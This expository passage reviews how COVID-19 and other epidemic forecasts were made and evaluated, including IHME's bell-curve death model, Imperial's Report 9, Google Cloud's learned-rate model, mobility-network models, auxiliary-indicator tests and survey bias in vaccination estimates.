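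Extracting facts from a report is easier than judging whether the event is dangerous. In *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026) removed the diagnostic terms from early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika, then asked three models whether each report described a disease of pandemic potential. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the most, and GPT-5 did poorly on mpox. But the study measured only sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that a model flagged. A model that flagged every report would have scored 100%, and the Robert Koch Institute's fortnight suggests that false alarms are the larger burden. The models had also trained on text written after all three outbreaks, so they may have recognised the diseases from descriptions in that text, which would not exist for a new disease.

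*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects data and issues risk levels on its own. It monitors eight official sources, including the US and Chinese CDCs. For diseases with a long record, it tests more than 30 forecasting models on the latest weeks and uses the one that performs best. For diseases with little or no record, a language model reads the available reports and chooses the risk level. Wei and colleagues report forecasts 9.68% better than the strongest competing systems on Chinese data and 14.04% better on American data. These gains apply only to diseases with a long record, because the system makes no numerical forecasts for the others.

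For diseases with a long record, EpiGuard assigns its highest level, "critical", whenever the latest count is in the top tenth of past values or the forecast exceeds the past maximum. Under that rule, a disease that follows its usual pattern will be "critical" about one week in ten, and winter flu will reach that level in almost any normal year.

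## Spring 2020: the death forecasts that guided the US government

After the alerts of December 2019, hospitals and governments soon needed to know how many people the new disease would kill, and when. On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington in Seattle, published online forecasts for every US state. They showed daily deaths and the hospital beds and ventilators needed over the next four months. The forecast national total was 81,114 deaths, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106. IHME had first built the model to help the university's hospitals prepare.

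Three days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, referred reporters to the site while explaining why President Trump was extending distancing guidelines to the end of April. IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as “the Chris Murray Model”* (2020) reproduces her remarks. Her team had reviewed 12 models and made its own estimate from reported cases before it learned of IHME's model, which gave about the same numbers. The model therefore supported the decision rather than prompting it. Its influence then grew, and Rocco, in *Trump’s fight over COVID-19 numbers*, judged that officials relied on it more than on any other model. On 27 April, according to the technology news site GeekWire, Trump cited its latest total when he said the country was probably heading to 60,000 or 70,000 deaths.

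### A bell curve with no transmission in it

In *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the IHME team explains that it modelled reported deaths directly, using a five-step method. The team distrusted case counts, which depended on how many tests a state could run. It also distrusted compartmental models that assumed random mixing, which implied millions of deaths because they left out how people and governments would respond.

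1. The team turned each place's cumulative deaths into a rate per head, adjusted for the age of the population, and started the clock when that rate passed 0.31 per million.
2. It counted the days from then until the authorities closed schools and businesses, told people to stay at home and restricted travel. In the first version, a day with one of these four measures in force counted as two-thirds of a day, a day with two as one-third, and a day with three or four as zero.
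3. It added the time that Wuhan had taken to get from lockdown to its peak in deaths, and used the result to estimate when daily deaths would peak in the new place.
4. It fitted a bell-shaped curve of daily deaths to the place's own figures, using that estimate of the peak as a guide.
5. It worked back from deaths to hospital needs, using the number of admissions per death and typical lengths of stay.

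At first Wuhan was the only place with a complete curve. By mid-April the team could use 13 places that had passed their peak: Wuhan, six Italian regions, four Spanish ones and two counties near Seattle. The team assumed that any state that had not yet ordered all the measures would do so within seven days (21 days from 17 April), and that every state would keep them in force.

The model's technical appendix, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the formula for the daily death rate on day t:

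$$D'(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\;e^{-\alpha^2 (t-\beta)^2}$$

Here p is the place's final cumulative death rate, β is the day of the peak, and α sets how steeply the curve rises and falls. The formula has no terms for infected people, susceptible people or the reproduction number.

The squared term makes the curve of daily deaths symmetric around its peak, so exactly half of all deaths come before the peak. If a state has had 1,000 deaths by its peak day, the model forecasts a final total of 2,000, whatever the state does next. The squared term also makes daily deaths fall by a larger percentage each day after the peak. In a compartmental model, if the reproduction number stays at a constant level below 1, daily deaths halve at regular intervals. The table compares the two declines for an epidemic that peaks at 2,000 deaths a day and takes two weeks to fall to half that number.

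| Days after the peak | Bell curve, deaths per day | Regular halving, deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 28 | 125 | 500 |
| 42 | 4 | 250 |
| 56 | under 1 | 125 |

The bell curve gives about 30,000 deaths after the peak, and regular halving gives about 40,000. The two curves are at the same level two weeks after the peak, so early data on the decline can't show which is right.

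The appendix acknowledges that many real peaks were wider or more lopsided than the formula allows. From 17 April, the team fitted places with enough data using a weighted sum of 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which allowed a plateau. But the last curve peaked only 12 days after the original estimate, and after that all 13 were in accelerating decline, so the model still could not produce a second wave. The Johns Hopkins review *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* noted that the approach limited the model's ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

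The curve's shape also affected the forecast intervals. Until early April, IHME calculated them from the uncertainty in the curve's parameters and assumed the curve had the right shape. Each simulated outcome was a smooth curve, so the intervals covered where the smooth curve might lie but not how daily counts vary around it because of chance and late reporting.

The team changed how it estimated uncertainty for the forecasts of 5 April. It hid the latest data from the model, forecast them, measured the errors and used the spread of those errors as the uncertainty. This was an improvement, but the method ignored the average error, so it did not raise new forecasts if earlier ones had been too low on average. The past errors also came from places under tightening restrictions, so they gave no information about what would happen when restrictions ended.

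### The test of the next-day forecasts

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded in each state. Its main test used forecasts made one day ahead, the easiest horizon. If the 95% prediction intervals were accurate, recorded deaths would fall outside them in about 5% of states, or two or three states, on a given day. The actual shares were 73% on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April.

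| Dates forecast | Version of the model | Share of states inside the 95% interval, one day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March–2 April (four dates) | Initial | 24–49% |
| 4–29 April (six dates) | Revised | 74–100% |
| 2 May | After the major revision | 45% |

Coverage improved in April mainly because the intervals became much wider. The central forecasts were no more accurate than before, and on some days they were worse. In early May the team narrowed the intervals, and coverage fell by about half. On 4 May, 71% of states reported fewer deaths than the lower limit of the interval forecast more than a day earlier.

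The direction of the errors changed from day to day in the first week. On 30 March, deaths were below the 95% interval in 47% of states, and on 31 March, they were above it in 51%. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Hey! Let’s check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* argued that these swings came from the counts, since the forecasts were smooth. Another pointed out that Montana had counted as a miss with only four deaths. Both points are fair and explain many of the misses, but the intervals were still flawed, because a 95% interval for a daily count has to allow for the noise in that count.

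Less demanding tests gave better results. In an update on 2 April, reprinted by the local news site Manchester Ink Link, IHME reported that its first national forecast had closely matched deaths over the week that followed it. But errors in different states partly cancel in a national total. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states*, a paper by a rival team, found that IHME's week-ahead forecasts of cumulative state deaths were off by 10.7% on average in late April. A cumulative total, however, consists mostly of deaths that happened before the forecast. If a state with 1,000 deaths has 300 more in a week, a forecast of 200 more misses a third of the new deaths but only 8% of the total.

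The model was originally built to forecast hospital needs, but there it erred in the opposite direction, projecting too much demand. On 2 April IHME projected a national peak of 262,092 hospital beds. The paper it posted later that month lowered the figure to 68,884. IHME (2020) attributed the first large cut, on 5 April, to new data on hospital use from several states. By then several states were using the model to plan field hospitals, and The Hill's *Models under scrutiny as coronavirus gets more politicized* reports that it had projected 10 or 20 times the capacity some states needed.

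### The jump of 4 May

On 4 May IHME raised its projection for the United States to 134,475 deaths by early August. The projection had been rising gradually for two weeks and had reached 72,433 in the 29 April release, though press accounts often describe the 4 May change as a jump from 60,000.

| Date | Projected US deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966–177,866 |
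| 20 April (figure then in force) | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563–130,666 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378–207,364 |

The new central estimate was above the upper limit given a week earlier. The United States recorded more than 150,000 deaths by 4 August. The March range had included that number, but the upper limit fell during April as data accumulated, and the 20 and 27 April ranges excluded it.

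Christopher Murray, IHME's director, told Fox News that projected deaths rose mainly because phone data showed people moving around more (Halon, 2020, *IHME director explains big spike in COVID death projections*). IHME also said that its earlier assumption of strict distancing through May no longer held. According to IHME (2020), 31 states expected to ease their measures by 11 May.

IHME had also replaced the model. The new version fitted a death curve first and then a compartmental model, whose transmission rate depended on mobility, testing, population density and temperature. Ruth Etzioni, who builds disease models at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, objected that the public explanation left this out. In *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name*, Etzioni (2020) pointed to one change in the update notes: the curve could now be a mix of 29 bell-shaped curves, which let forecast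 deaths fall more slowly. She thought this alone could explain a substantial part of the increase. She also noted that IHME no longer expected Washington State to be ready to reopen on 28 May, although neither policy nor mobility there had changed much.

IHME's release also included European forecasts, which still came from curve-fitting because the institute had not yet applied the new model to Europe. Although curve-fitting could not represent reopening, these forecasts rose by 50% for the United Kingdom, 23% for Germany, 15% for France, 13% for Italy and 10% for Spain, compared with 86% for the United States. The comparison is rough because each country also had new data, but it suggests that the slow decline of real epidemics accounted for part of the American increase, and that rising mobility and the new model accounted for much of the rest.

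### The critique and the defence

Three weeks before the jump, the epidemiologists Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) set out the main objections in *Caution Warranted*. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run short of beds and that distancing should continue, but criticized the projections for resting on "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis".

Jewell and colleagues compared the method to Farr's law, the idea that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve, which goes back to an 1840 report by the English statistician William Farr. Many bell curves fit the early part of an epidemic about equally well but imply different sizes and lengths for the whole epidemic. Jewell and colleagues cited a 1990 attempt to apply the law to AIDS, which projected that the US epidemic would fade by the mid-1990s after about 200,000 cases. The country passed that number within a few years.

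They also doubted that distancing would have the same effect everywhere. China had locked down Wuhan after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early, so using curves from such places to project deaths in American states was optimistic. The death counts were unreliable too. In Bergamo, in northern Italy, deaths above the normal level were several times the official COVID-19 toll. The projections were also unstable, with New York's projected death toll rising from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days.

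Most of this proved correct, as declines were slow and second waves came. Their suggestion that the model might be reliable for short-term projections fits the national and cumulative figures, but not the prediction intervals for daily deaths in each state that Marchant and colleagues tested.

*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) defended the April model as a scenario projection, not a forecast. Its author, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, disclosed that he had been a visiting fellow at IHME and had published with Murray. The website's heading read "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". A forecast would have required IHME to argue that all states would impose such measures, which it never did. On this reading, 60,000 deaths was a best case, so a higher toll could not prove the model wrong, and the public should have found the number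 alarming because the country was plainly not going to meet the condition. By 3 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) had noted that Alabama and Missouri had no stay-at-home order and that Trump wanted to reopen as soon as possible.

Schroeder concedes that IHME's own statements are evidence against this view. In an April 2020 interview with Fox News, Murray said his team aimed to produce "the best possible forecasts" for hospitals. The April paper opens by saying that planners need forecasts of the most likely trajectory.

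Even on Schroeder's interpretation, the model failed in New York State, which met its condition by keeping a stay-at-home order in force from 22 March until at least mid-May. On 2 April, IHME projected 16,261 deaths there, with an upper limit of 20,962. By 4 May, its lower limit was 29,248. New York City had begun counting probable deaths in the meantime, but the first batch of 3,778 is too small to explain the difference.

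The national forecast had the same problem. On 20 April, when more than 40,000 Americans had died, the model projected 60,308 deaths by August. The count passed that on 29 April. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it about three weeks earlier, so those deaths came from infections in early April or before, when most Americans were under stay-at-home orders and no state had reopened. Schroeder subtracts 60,000 from the actual 107,000 deaths by the end of May to estimate that the failure to keep strict distancing caused about 47,000 deaths. He says this holds only if the model was accurate, which the New York figures give strong reason to doubt.

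His distinction between forecasts and projections is still useful for making decisions. A hospital buying ventilators needs a forecast, but a governor choosing a policy needs a projection for each option, and the early IHME model could supply a projection for only one. The White House nevertheless cited it to support a one-month extension, a policy the model did not cover.

Some users did check the model against local conditions. The Iowa Department of Public Health's *Critique of IHME Model for COVID-19 Projections* found the model's estimate of deaths in Iowa reasonable but warned that the model might understate the risk of wider spread. The model assumed a stay-at-home order, which Iowa never issued.

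### Imperial College's Report 9

The best-known projection of that spring took the opposite approach. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. The team simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States who met and could infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Each policy in the simulation removed some of these contacts.

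In the simulation, with a basic reproduction number of 2.4 and no change in behaviour, about 81% of people caught the virus, and about 510,000 died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating cases, quarantining households and shielding the elderly roughly halved the deaths, but hospitals were still overwhelmed. Only much stricter measures, maintained or repeated until a vaccine arrived, kept hospital demand within capacity.

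Ferguson and colleagues called the no-action case unlikely, but many readers took it as a forecast and later cited the much lower death tolls as proof that the model had failed. Actual tolls can't test the 2.2 million deaths projected for that case, because no country went through the epidemic with behaviour unchanged. Murray encouraged the confusion in April 2020 when he contrasted his own figure of about 60,000 with models that suggested "a million plus deaths". He was comparing a projection that assumed strict distancing with one that assumed none.

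Ferguson had written much of the simulation's code more than a decade earlier for pandemic influenza, and outsiders could not inspect it when the report appeared. The team released a reworked version in late April. Software engineers criticised the code's style and found settings in which identical inputs gave different outputs. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then reran the simulations independently and obtained results that closely matched the report's, though this did not test whether the inputs were right.

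Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that 19 of the code's 940 parameters had most of the influence on its results. The code magnified uncertainty in those 19 inputs by up to 300% in its output, and its simulations fitted the observed deaths poorly.

Errors in the reproduction number compound quickly. Report 9 took 6.5 days as the average time between one infection and the next, so four weeks contain a little over four rounds of infection. If the true reproduction number is 3.5 and not 2.4, the latest round after four weeks is about five times as large as the model predicts. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) found that the simulation would have forecast the British first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. Contrary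 to Report 9's popular reputation, its strict scenarios were therefore too optimistic, because a faster-spreading virus infects more people before a lockdown takes effect.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic it predicts. If a forecast of 2,000 hospital admissions a day persuades people to stay at home and only 500 arrive, the forecast was wrong but may have saved lives. A reassuring forecast can also prove wrong if it leads people to relax. Etzioni describes how IHME's lower figure in April set off complaints that the country had overreacted, which put pressure on officials to reopen. The think tank CSET adds that policy alters the data fed to a model, for example by changing who gets tested.

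Anyone whose forecast was too high can claim that it prompted people to act, so the claim needs evidence, such as the timing of the errors. Because of the three-week lag between infection and death, people's response to a forecast can barely affect deaths in the following two weeks. Errors in that period, including those in IHME's next-day intervals, need another explanation. People heeding a warning also can't explain a death toll above the forecast.

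Behavioural data can also test whether a forecast was wrong because people changed their behaviour in response to it. If so, their movements should have changed after the forecast by more than the forecaster had allowed for, and the error should be smaller in places where they did not change that much. IHME's lower April projections partly fail this test. Murray said southern states had distanced more than expected, but the model had already assumed that every state would adopt all the measures within a week, which left little room for such a surprise. In its early April notes, IHME also attributed the lower projections to new hospital data and to seven more places having passed their peak.

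In KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, Etzioni warned that people would see the falling projections as proof that the government's response had prevented a catastrophe, even though the first predictions were unreliable.

The most direct way to test whether unexpected behaviour caused a forecast's error is to rerun the original model with the behaviour that actually occurred and see whether the error disappears. If it remains, the model was wrong. This test requires an archived copy of the code and a model that accepts behaviour as an input. Rice and colleagues showed that it was possible with Imperial's simulation. IHME's first model accepted only the dates of the measures, so nobody could use it to estimate what would have happened with half the compliance.

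### "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed"

In 2020 John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his criticism of weak medical research, wrote *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* with Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, who had both worked on the test of IHME's next-day forecasts. The paper extended the criticism of IHME's forecasts to epidemic forecasting in general. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, models that were highly sensitive to their inputs, secrecy, groupthink and selective reporting. They wanted forecasting to continue, but asked forecasters to publish full probability distributions and keep checking their models against results. They also wanted governments to weigh the harms of lockdowns against the deaths that a model projected.

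Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that most outbreaks die out but a few kill millions, so the rare extremes dominate any average. A forecast of a single expected number is therefore almost worthless, and its failure is not an argument against precaution. They held that the possibility of a very large epidemic justified acting early, while infections were still few, even if nobody could forecast its eventual size.

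The two sides agree that single-number forecasts of a pandemic's size deserve little trust. They disagree about who has to prove their case when forecasts are poor, and better forecast scores would not settle that disagreement. Ioannidis and his co-authors want evidence that a drastic measure does more good than harm, while Taleb and his co-authors want evidence that going without it is safe.

Ioannidis had also calculated, in an essay for the news site STAT on 17 March 2020, that the United States would have about 10,000 deaths if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. The country passed 10,000 deaths on 6 April, and critics have cited his estimate against him ever since. The estimate was conditional, like Imperial's 2.2 million deaths, and the fair objection is that he gave no reason to expect infections to stop at 1%.

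The title of the 2020 paper claims more than its evidence supports. The paper reports a close test of one prominent model and striking failures from others, but no systematic sample of forecasts made in advance. Judging forecasting in general required scoring many models on the same weeks and places, and the US Forecast Hub had only begun to collect the forecasts needed for this that April.

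## Mobility, survey and search data in machine-learning forecasts, 2020–2021

IHME's first model included the dates of stay-at-home orders but no data on whether people followed them. Location-data companies, Google, Facebook and health insurers had more direct evidence and began sharing it with researchers during 2020. Forecasters hoped these data would show a rise in infections before the official counts did, and they used machine learning to weight each source.

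### What each data stream measures

The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University opened COVIDcast, a public database of such data, in April 2020. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks et al., 2021) describes more than 170 daily series for the United States, most of them by county. The series capture different stages of an illness. An infected person may lose the sense of smell and search for the symptom online, mention it to a neighbour who is answering a survey, visit a doctor who bills an insurer, and only then take the test that adds the case to the official count.

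| Data stream | What it measures | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Phone mobility | Time away from home, distance travelled, visits to bars and restaurants | Records movement, not infection, and only for people whose phones share their location |
| Symptom survey (Delphi with Facebook) | Share of people who have symptoms, or who know someone nearby who is ill | About two days late and rarely revised, but the respondents are volunteers |
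| Google searches | Searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week late in 2020, and missing for most small areas |
| Insurance claims | Share of outpatient visits for COVID-19 or similar symptoms | Three to five days late, then heavily revised |
| Wastewater | Amount of the virus's genetic material in sewage | Covers people who never take a test, but is hard to convert into a number of infections |

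Rodríguez and colleagues list wastewater among the newer data sources for forecasting. It was not in COVIDcast's published list of sources, and the models described below did not use it, so their results don't show how much it would have helped.

These streams are useful partly because their errors have different causes from errors in the official counts. On 16 July 2020, San Antonio reported 4,810 backlogged cases, and the county's case curve jumped. Delphi's survey, which received only about 350 responses a day from the county, showed no jump. The other streams have their own distortions. At Thanksgiving and New Year, the COVID-19 share of insurance claims rose sharply because people postponed routine appointments, which reduced total visits.

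Reinhart and colleagues checked how well five of the series matched reported cases between April 2020 and April 2021. For much of that year, the survey question about sick acquaintances was the best indicator of which counties had the most cases, ahead of the series from medical claims and antigen tests. But forecasters already have the case counts, so an extra series is useful only if it adds information that past cases do not contain. Correlation with reported cases can't show whether it does.

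### Google Cloud's model with learned rates

A forecaster can add such a series to a regression, as ARGO did with search terms for influenza. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020), from Google Cloud, instead uses the data to set the rates of a compartmental model. The model extends the usual susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered states by separating confirmed from undetected infections, because most infections went undetected early on and people with undetected infections spread the virus more freely. It also adds states for patients in hospital, in intensive care and on ventilators, and for deaths.

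The number of new infections on day t is

$$\left(\beta^{(d)}_t\, I^{(d)}_{t-1} + \beta^{(u)}_t\, I^{(u)}_{t-1}\right)\frac{S_{t-1}}{N}$$

where I⁽ᵈ⁾ and I⁽ᵘ⁾ are the numbers of documented and undocumented infected people, and each group has its own transmission rate β. In a standard model β is a constant. Here it changes daily with the data for each place i:

$$\beta_{i,t} = \sigma\!\left(c + b_i + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{i,t}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

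The vector x contains the inputs, such as mobility and school closures over recent days, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant c are the same for every place, and b_i is an adjustment for place i. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose c + b_i is −1.5, the weight on mobility is 1.5 and the weight on school closure is −0.5. With normal mobility (1) and open schools, the sum is 0 and β is 0.5. If mobility falls to 0.4 and schools close, the sum is −1.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.4, and β falls to about 0.2.

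Every other rate in the model has a similar equation with its own inputs. In the version Google tested in winter 2020–21, mobility and government restrictions affected the transmission rates, while symptom searches and test numbers affected the rates of diagnosis and hospital admission. Nobody observes these rates directly, so the team ran all the equations forward, compared the results with reported cases, deaths and hospital numbers, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. It also penalised reproduction numbers above 5, and it penalised large values of b_i to prevent the model from fitting each state with its own constant instead of using the data.

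The team trained the model on a mixture of real figures and its own earlier predictions to keep small errors from building up as much from day to day. Without the mixture, the average error for state deaths two weeks ahead rose from 33 to 793 on one test date.

Forecasting four weeks ahead also requires mobility data for those weeks, so a separate model predicted each input from its own past values. The forecast therefore assumed that behaviour would follow its recent pattern. In a later test, the team replaced the predicted restrictions with those governments actually imposed, and accuracy improved on all but one of the dates.

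For summer 2020, Arık and colleagues compared the model with several others from the US Forecast Hub. The closest competitor was YYG, a compartmental model with fixed rates and an allowance for reopening. It used none of the additional data. The table gives each model's average error, in deaths per state, for forecasts 14 days ahead.

| Forecast date, 2020 | Google Cloud | YYG |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 35.8 | 46.5 |
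| 26 May | 29.4 | 37.7 |
| 2 June | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| 9 June | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| 16 June | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| 23 June | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| 30 June | 46.5 | 35.1 |
| **Average** | **38.4** | **37.8** |

Google's model did better on four dates and YYG on three, and their averages were almost the same. The paper stresses that Google's model also forecast cases and hospital use, while YYG was tuned only for deaths.

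*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021) reports a stronger test. The team published a new 28-day forecast for the United States and Japan every day for the eight weeks ending on 9 January 2021, except on a few days when data errors or software bugs prevented it. The national US forecasts were off by an average of 7.1% for new deaths and 18.6% for new cases. In Japan, where there were far fewer deaths to learn from, the errors were 28.8% for deaths and 26.7% for cases. For individual US states, the average error in new deaths was 24.2%, since errors in different states no longer cancelled out. Hospital forecasts were much worse, with national errors of 59% for patients in hospital and 66% for those in intensive care. Even so, the model was the most accurate of the nine that forecast hospital numbers.

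Google's model had a smaller absolute error for cumulative deaths than 32 of 33 others, though only 13 of the differences were statistically significant. None of the differences for cases were significant. These results are good, but they come from the model's developers and cover only one winter wave, before vaccines or new variants had reached much of either population.

The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed. Replacing the learned rates with constant ones, which cut out the mobility, search and weather data, worsened death forecasts by only 1.6% (± 2.9 percentage points). Removing the training mixture worsened them by 34.9%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the equations and the training method, and the gain from the additional data was too small to distinguish from zero. In similar earlier tests, the learned rates halved the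 error for 25 May 2020 but reduced it by only 8% for 8 June. Those tests used figures that agencies had revised after the forecast dates.

Google presented the learned weights as explanations, but they need to be interpreted with caution. In the US model, school closure ranked as the most important influence on transmission by undocumented cases, ahead of bar and restaurant closure. Governments often imposed such measures at about the same time, so a model fitted to the results cannot easily separate their effects. In the Japanese model, the second most important input was the standard error of a symptom survey, well ahead of the share of people who reported symptoms. The standard error cannot itself affect transmission, so it presumably ranked high because it varied along with something that does.

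### A network model of visits to restaurants and shops

Google's model reduced each state's movement to an index, whereas *Mobility network modeling explains higher SARS-CoV-2 infection rates among disadvantaged groups* (Chang, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) kept the individual destinations. It used data from SafeGraph, a company that collects locations from phone apps, for ten large US metropolitan areas with a combined 98 million people between 1 March and 2 May 2020. The data gave the hourly number of visitors from each of 56,945 neighbourhoods to each of 552,758 places, such as restaurants, gyms and churches.

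Each neighbourhood had its own compartmental model. In every simulated hour, some residents visited places and could infect others there. The chance of infection depended on the number of infectious visitors, the floor area and the length of stay. People could also catch the virus in their own neighbourhood. The researchers fitted only three numbers for each metropolitan area: a scale for transmission at places, a scale for transmission in neighbourhoods, and the share of people infected at the start. All three stayed constant, so any change in the simulated epidemic's course had to come from the movement data or growing immunity.

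The model was fitted to cases up to 14 April and predicted those from 15 April to 9 May reasonably well. It did better than both a version that used only the total number of visits and one that used no mobility data. It also correctly predicted higher infection rates in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, although the team had not fitted it to those differences. Residents of those neighbourhoods had cut their movements less, and the places they visited were smaller and more crowded.

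The comparison supports the use of detailed movement data, but it did not test forecasting, because the model received the actual phone data for the weeks it predicted. A forecaster in mid-April would have had to guess how much people would move. The result is closer to a scenario projection with a correct assumption about movement.

Chang and colleagues used the model mainly to compare ways of reopening. In the Chicago area, a full return to early-March movement would have infected another 32% of the population within a month. Limiting each place to 20% of its maximum occupancy would have prevented more than 80% of those infections and reduced visits by 42%. The reduction was fairly small because the limit affected only crowded hours. In the simulation of the spring wave, 85% of the infections from visits to places in Chicago occurred at 10% of those places, and full-service restaurants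 were the riskiest category to reopen.

The restaurant result was not checked against observations because nobody had counted infections by type of place. According to the project's website, *COVID-19 Mobility Network Modeling*, the Stanford team fitted the model only to total cases in each metropolitan area. The ranking of places therefore depends on the assumption about crowding and time spent. The team also warns against applying results from spring 2020 to later periods, because people had since changed their habits and begun to wear masks, which the model leaves out. *Quantifying the importance and location of SARS-CoV-2 transmission events* (2022), another study of transmission in large metropolitan areas, concluded that places are not dangerous on their own and that the risk also depends on how visitors behave.

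### A controlled test of the added data

Comparing two complete models rarely shows what a data stream contributes, since the models differ in many other ways. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, kept the model the same and changed only the data. Their starting point was an autoregressive model that predicts cases a days ahead from the case rate today, a week ago and two weeks ago. They then added the same three values of one other indicator, X:

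$$\text{quantile of } Y_{t+a} = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{t-7j}$$

Y is the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people. The team fitted the equation separately for seven quantiles, which together gave a median and three prediction intervals. It forecast this rate 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties that share major hospitals. The forecasts covered every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, and each was fitted only to the previous 21 days of data.

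The simple model without any added data was already competitive with many of the leading case forecasts at the Forecast Hub. Adding any one of the five indicators improved its forecasts modestly overall. The best models had a weighted interval score (WIS) about 20% lower than that of the Hub's baseline at one week ahead, but only about 10% lower at three weeks. The simple model accounted for part of this advantage, so the indicators contributed less than these percentages.

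| Indicator added | Effect on case forecasts overall | When cases were rising |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a confirmed COVID-19 diagnosis | Among the largest gains one week ahead | No gain on average |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | Among the largest gains one week ahead | No gain on average, and some very poor forecasts |
| Claims for COVID-like symptoms | Almost none, because of heavy revisions | No gain on average, and some very poor forecasts |
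| Survey: knows someone who is ill | Moderate, and the largest three weeks ahead | No gain on average |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | Moderate | Better on average |

Most of the benefit from the indicators came when cases were flat or falling. McDonald and colleagues give a plausible explanation: the indicators led cases more clearly in those periods than during rises. This is disappointing for an early-warning system, because a hospital gains much less from a forecast that cases will stay low than from warning of a rise.

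The search data were the exception, but the test favoured them. Google published them at least a week late throughout 2020, and the researchers used them as if they had been available immediately. They argued, fairly, that Google could have removed the delay, but a forecaster at the time would not have had the figures. On the other hand, the search data covered only about 105 of the 306 regions on average, and the team entered zero for the rest, which probably reduced the benefit.

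Two further checks make the main result more credible. When the team replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history, the improvement disappeared, so the real indicators did contain information. Repeating the experiment with final, revised figures instead of those available on each date improved scores by up to 10%, about as much as the best model's entire advantage over the baseline at three weeks. It also changed the ranking, because the two series on COVID-like symptoms performed about equally well on final data, but the one with heavier revisions did worse on the data available at the time.

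The benefits were also less clear for whole states than for hospital regions. Case counts are noisier in small areas, so a second measurement helps more there.

### Why a large sample does not remove bias

Vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check the surveys, because governments counted the doses. The US version of Delphi's survey averaged 50,000 answers a day, and in the spring of 2021 it still put the share of vaccinated adults far too high. Such a survey can be wrong by many times its stated margin of error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* explains this by splitting a survey's error into three factors:

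$$\text{estimate} - \text{truth} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and being vaccinated. It is close to zero in a random sample and positive if vaccinated people are more willing to answer.

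If 250,000 people answer a survey in a country of 250 million adults, half of whom are vaccinated, then f is 0.001, √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.6 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 16 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of that size gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 points. Doubling the number of answers would narrow the interval but still leave an error of about 11 points.

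The effective sample size expresses the same error as the size of the random sample that would be equally inaccurate on average. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{error}^2}$$

In the example this is 0.25 ÷ 0.158², or 10, so 10 people chosen at random would have given as accurate an estimate as the 250,000 volunteers.

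Between May and September 2021, the Facebook survey in India, with a median sample of 25,000, overestimated first-dose vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. A survey by the polling firm CVoter, with a median sample of 2,700, overestimated it by an average of 14 points. With σ at its largest possible value, these average errors correspond to random samples of about two people for Facebook and about 13 for CVoter. The Facebook estimate was already weighted to correct for differences between respondents and the population.

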